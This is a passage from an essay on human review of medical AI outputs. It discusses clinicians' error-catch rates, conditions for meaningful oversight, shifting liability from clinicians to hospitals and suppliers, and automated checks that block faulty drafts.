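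The example implies that doctors will accept some advice they believe is wrong if overriding it takes more work and carries more legal risk than accepting it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of doctors the same faulty advice and requiring only one group to justify an override.

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor, also thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA or national accreditation laboratories can do some of this work centrally, and the hospital can do some of it locally before using a product. These bodies would check whether the product works before a clinician relies on it, but they don't know the individual patient, so the clinician would still have to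 judge whether the advice suits that patient.

### When AI does better alone

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that on some complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone have outperformed people who could use the same systems. This contradicts what the article calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone.

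It is easy to see how a reviewer could lower accuracy. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 answers right. The reviewer corrects 3 of the 10 wrong answers but spoils 4 of the right ones, which leaves 89. More generally, review improves accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s,

where e is the share of drafts with an error, c is the catch rate and s is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer makes wrong. As the AI improves, the reviewer has less room for mistakes of her own. If 2% of drafts are wrong and she catches 30% of those, she does more harm than good once she spoils more than about one correct draft in 163. This is a realistic worry, since the physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses improved 4 cases and worsened 13.

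The formula weights all errors equally, but a safety check should give more weight to more harmful ones. A reviewer who makes four follow-up plans slightly worse but catches one missed case of diabetic ketoacidosis has lowered the average and may have saved a child's life.

According to the article, the tests also don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, many participants had never used advanced generative AI, and studies in live clinics are still necessary. Written cases are also limited because somebody has already gathered the relevant facts. An AI system could reason perfectly from the carers' notes and still propose regular food, because the therapist's assessment was not among them.

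Even clear evidence that AI performs better on a real ward would not show that a hospital should remove the approver. It might show that she should stop rewriting diagnoses. She could instead confirm the facts she knows better than the software does, and approve or refuse the draft as a whole.

### Four conditions for a real review

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen respond to the critics in *npj Digital Medicine* by setting conditions for oversight. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, which summarises their commentary, reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Organisations should build these in at every stage, from buying a product to retiring it.

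The conditions help explain past failures. The Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches had no time to assess anything. A junior carer who sees the wrong diet before lunch but can't block it lacks authority. The summariser in London had spotted the false diagnosis, but the software still accepted it, so the summariser had little practical ability to intervene.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a good review. Physicians in the patient-message experiment could rewrite any draft but still missed most of the errors. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had training in LLMs, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

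A reviewer who understands the system may still not know enough about the case. A nurse may know that the assistant tends to leave out food texture and still approve "eating normally" because she can't see the therapist's assessment. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* addresses this by requiring that clinicians can inspect the underlying clinical information. It also requires that they can proceed safely when the system is unavailable. A team that can no longer write its notes without the scribe will accept poor drafts, even if it has the power to refuse them. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* similarly argues that patients' right to refuse AI is meaningful only if they have a reasonable alternative.

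A hospital could easily meet all four conditions on paper. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that a nominal human checkpoint can comply with procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged. It recommends that institutions specify who reviews, when, with what information and with what power to reverse a decision. Specifying these details makes the review easier to inspect, but only an audit or a planted-error test would show whether reviewers catch errors.

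### Making institutions liable

A reviewer controls very few of these conditions. Her employer decides how many drafts she gets per shift and what she may reject, and the supplier decides what the screen shows. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 13 papers that leave responsibility with the clinician and two that describe how much influence over decisions has moved to suppliers, implementers and workflow designers.

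*From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that clinicians in the UK and the EU are still exposed to legal liability that manufacturers often disclaim. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, most participants thought clinicians should bear ultimate responsibility for patient outcomes, but one doctor asked, about cases where the AI's advice is wrong, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

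Abulibdeh and colleagues propose moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI tools. In many countries, employers already pay compensation when an employee is negligent. The proposal would therefore matter most when the reviewer was not negligent, for example if a nurse did everything a reasonable nurse could do in the 45 seconds the hospital allowed her.

Liability could also change how much time a clinician gets to review each draft. Suppose a hospital halves its review time, which saves £1 per draft but lets through one more serious error in every 1,000 drafts. If each error leads to £20,000 in compensation, the change costs an average of £20 per draft in compensation. A hospital that has to pay this will restore the review time, while one that can leave the claim to the clinician's own insurer will see only the £1 saving.

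That incentive depends on patients making claims. If only one in 50 harmed patients discovers the error and claims, the expected compensation falls to 40p per draft, and the hospital saves money by keeping the shorter reviews. Many patients will never learn of an omission, so liability would work much better alongside compulsory audits.

If institutions took on all the liability, the BMJ's complaint could also apply to them. A care home with 40 residents can't inspect a model's training data or test every update any more than its nurses can. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests dividing responsibility instead. Developers would be responsible for documenting limitations and validating updates, healthcare organisations for local evaluation, training and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output in the patient's context. Lawyers would still argue over cases where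 all three made mistakes, but each party would be responsible for something it controls.

### Checks that run before the reviewer

When software takes over some of the checking, the effect depends on whether it adds a safeguard or removes one. The radiology case study describes software for prostate scans that rules out disease in clear cases and sends uncertain ones to manual review. This saves radiologists' time, but a cancer the software confidently misses may never reach a radiologist. The study recommends letting users override the software and send any case to a radiologist, for instance if the image is poor, and having them document the reason.

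A check that only blocks drafts is safer. For example, the care home's software could refuse any diet entry that contradicts the therapist's latest recommendation and still send everything else to the nurse. If such a check removed half of the 80 errors in the clinics' weekly drafts, and reviewers caught 30% of the rest, 28 would get through instead of 56. If reviewers relied on the software and caught only 10%, 36 would get through, and even if they stopped checking altogether, only 40 would.

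Checks that block AI drafts can fail patients by stopping correct ones. For example, a therapist's new recommendation might be in an unread letter while the software still enforces the old one. Somebody has to be responsible for the check and its mistakes, as with any other shared care rule.

### Which disputes evidence could settle

If a hospital knew that its reviewers' catch rate was 95%, the charge that review is symbolic would fail for errors that a reviewer can find in a single case. A rate of 5% would make the defenders' appeal to context look weak, because it would mean that reviewers' knowledge of their patients rarely changed anything. Trials could also show whether the burden of overriding AI makes doctors accept bad advice, whether AI does better alone on a real ward, and whether van de Sande's conditions raise the catch rate.

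The hospital could not use either figure to decide whom to blame for the errors that got through. Even if reviewers caught 95% of faulty drafts, the clinics with 80 a week would release four of them. A reviewer who misses one error in 20 is doing very well, and a manager who disciplined her for each miss would be punishing her for ordinary human error. The four patients could still reasonably want an explanation and, if the error hurt them, compensation.

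People disagree partly because "responsible" covers several jobs that different people can do. Supporters of naming a responsible professional mostly want someone who can explain the decision and refuse a bad one. The BMJ article objects to making that person guarantee somebody else's product. If a resident chokes after a nurse approves "regular food", the nurse or her manager can tell the family what happened, the home can compensate them, and the supplier can correct the template.

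The nurse may also deserve blame, depending on what she could see and how long she had, but people who agree on those facts could still judge her differently. Some would say that a signature is a promise and that she should have refused to sign without the therapist's assessment. That view is reasonable if the home lets her leave drafts unsigned, but much less so if she had 79 other drafts to finish within the hour and a manager who counted the ones she had not cleared.
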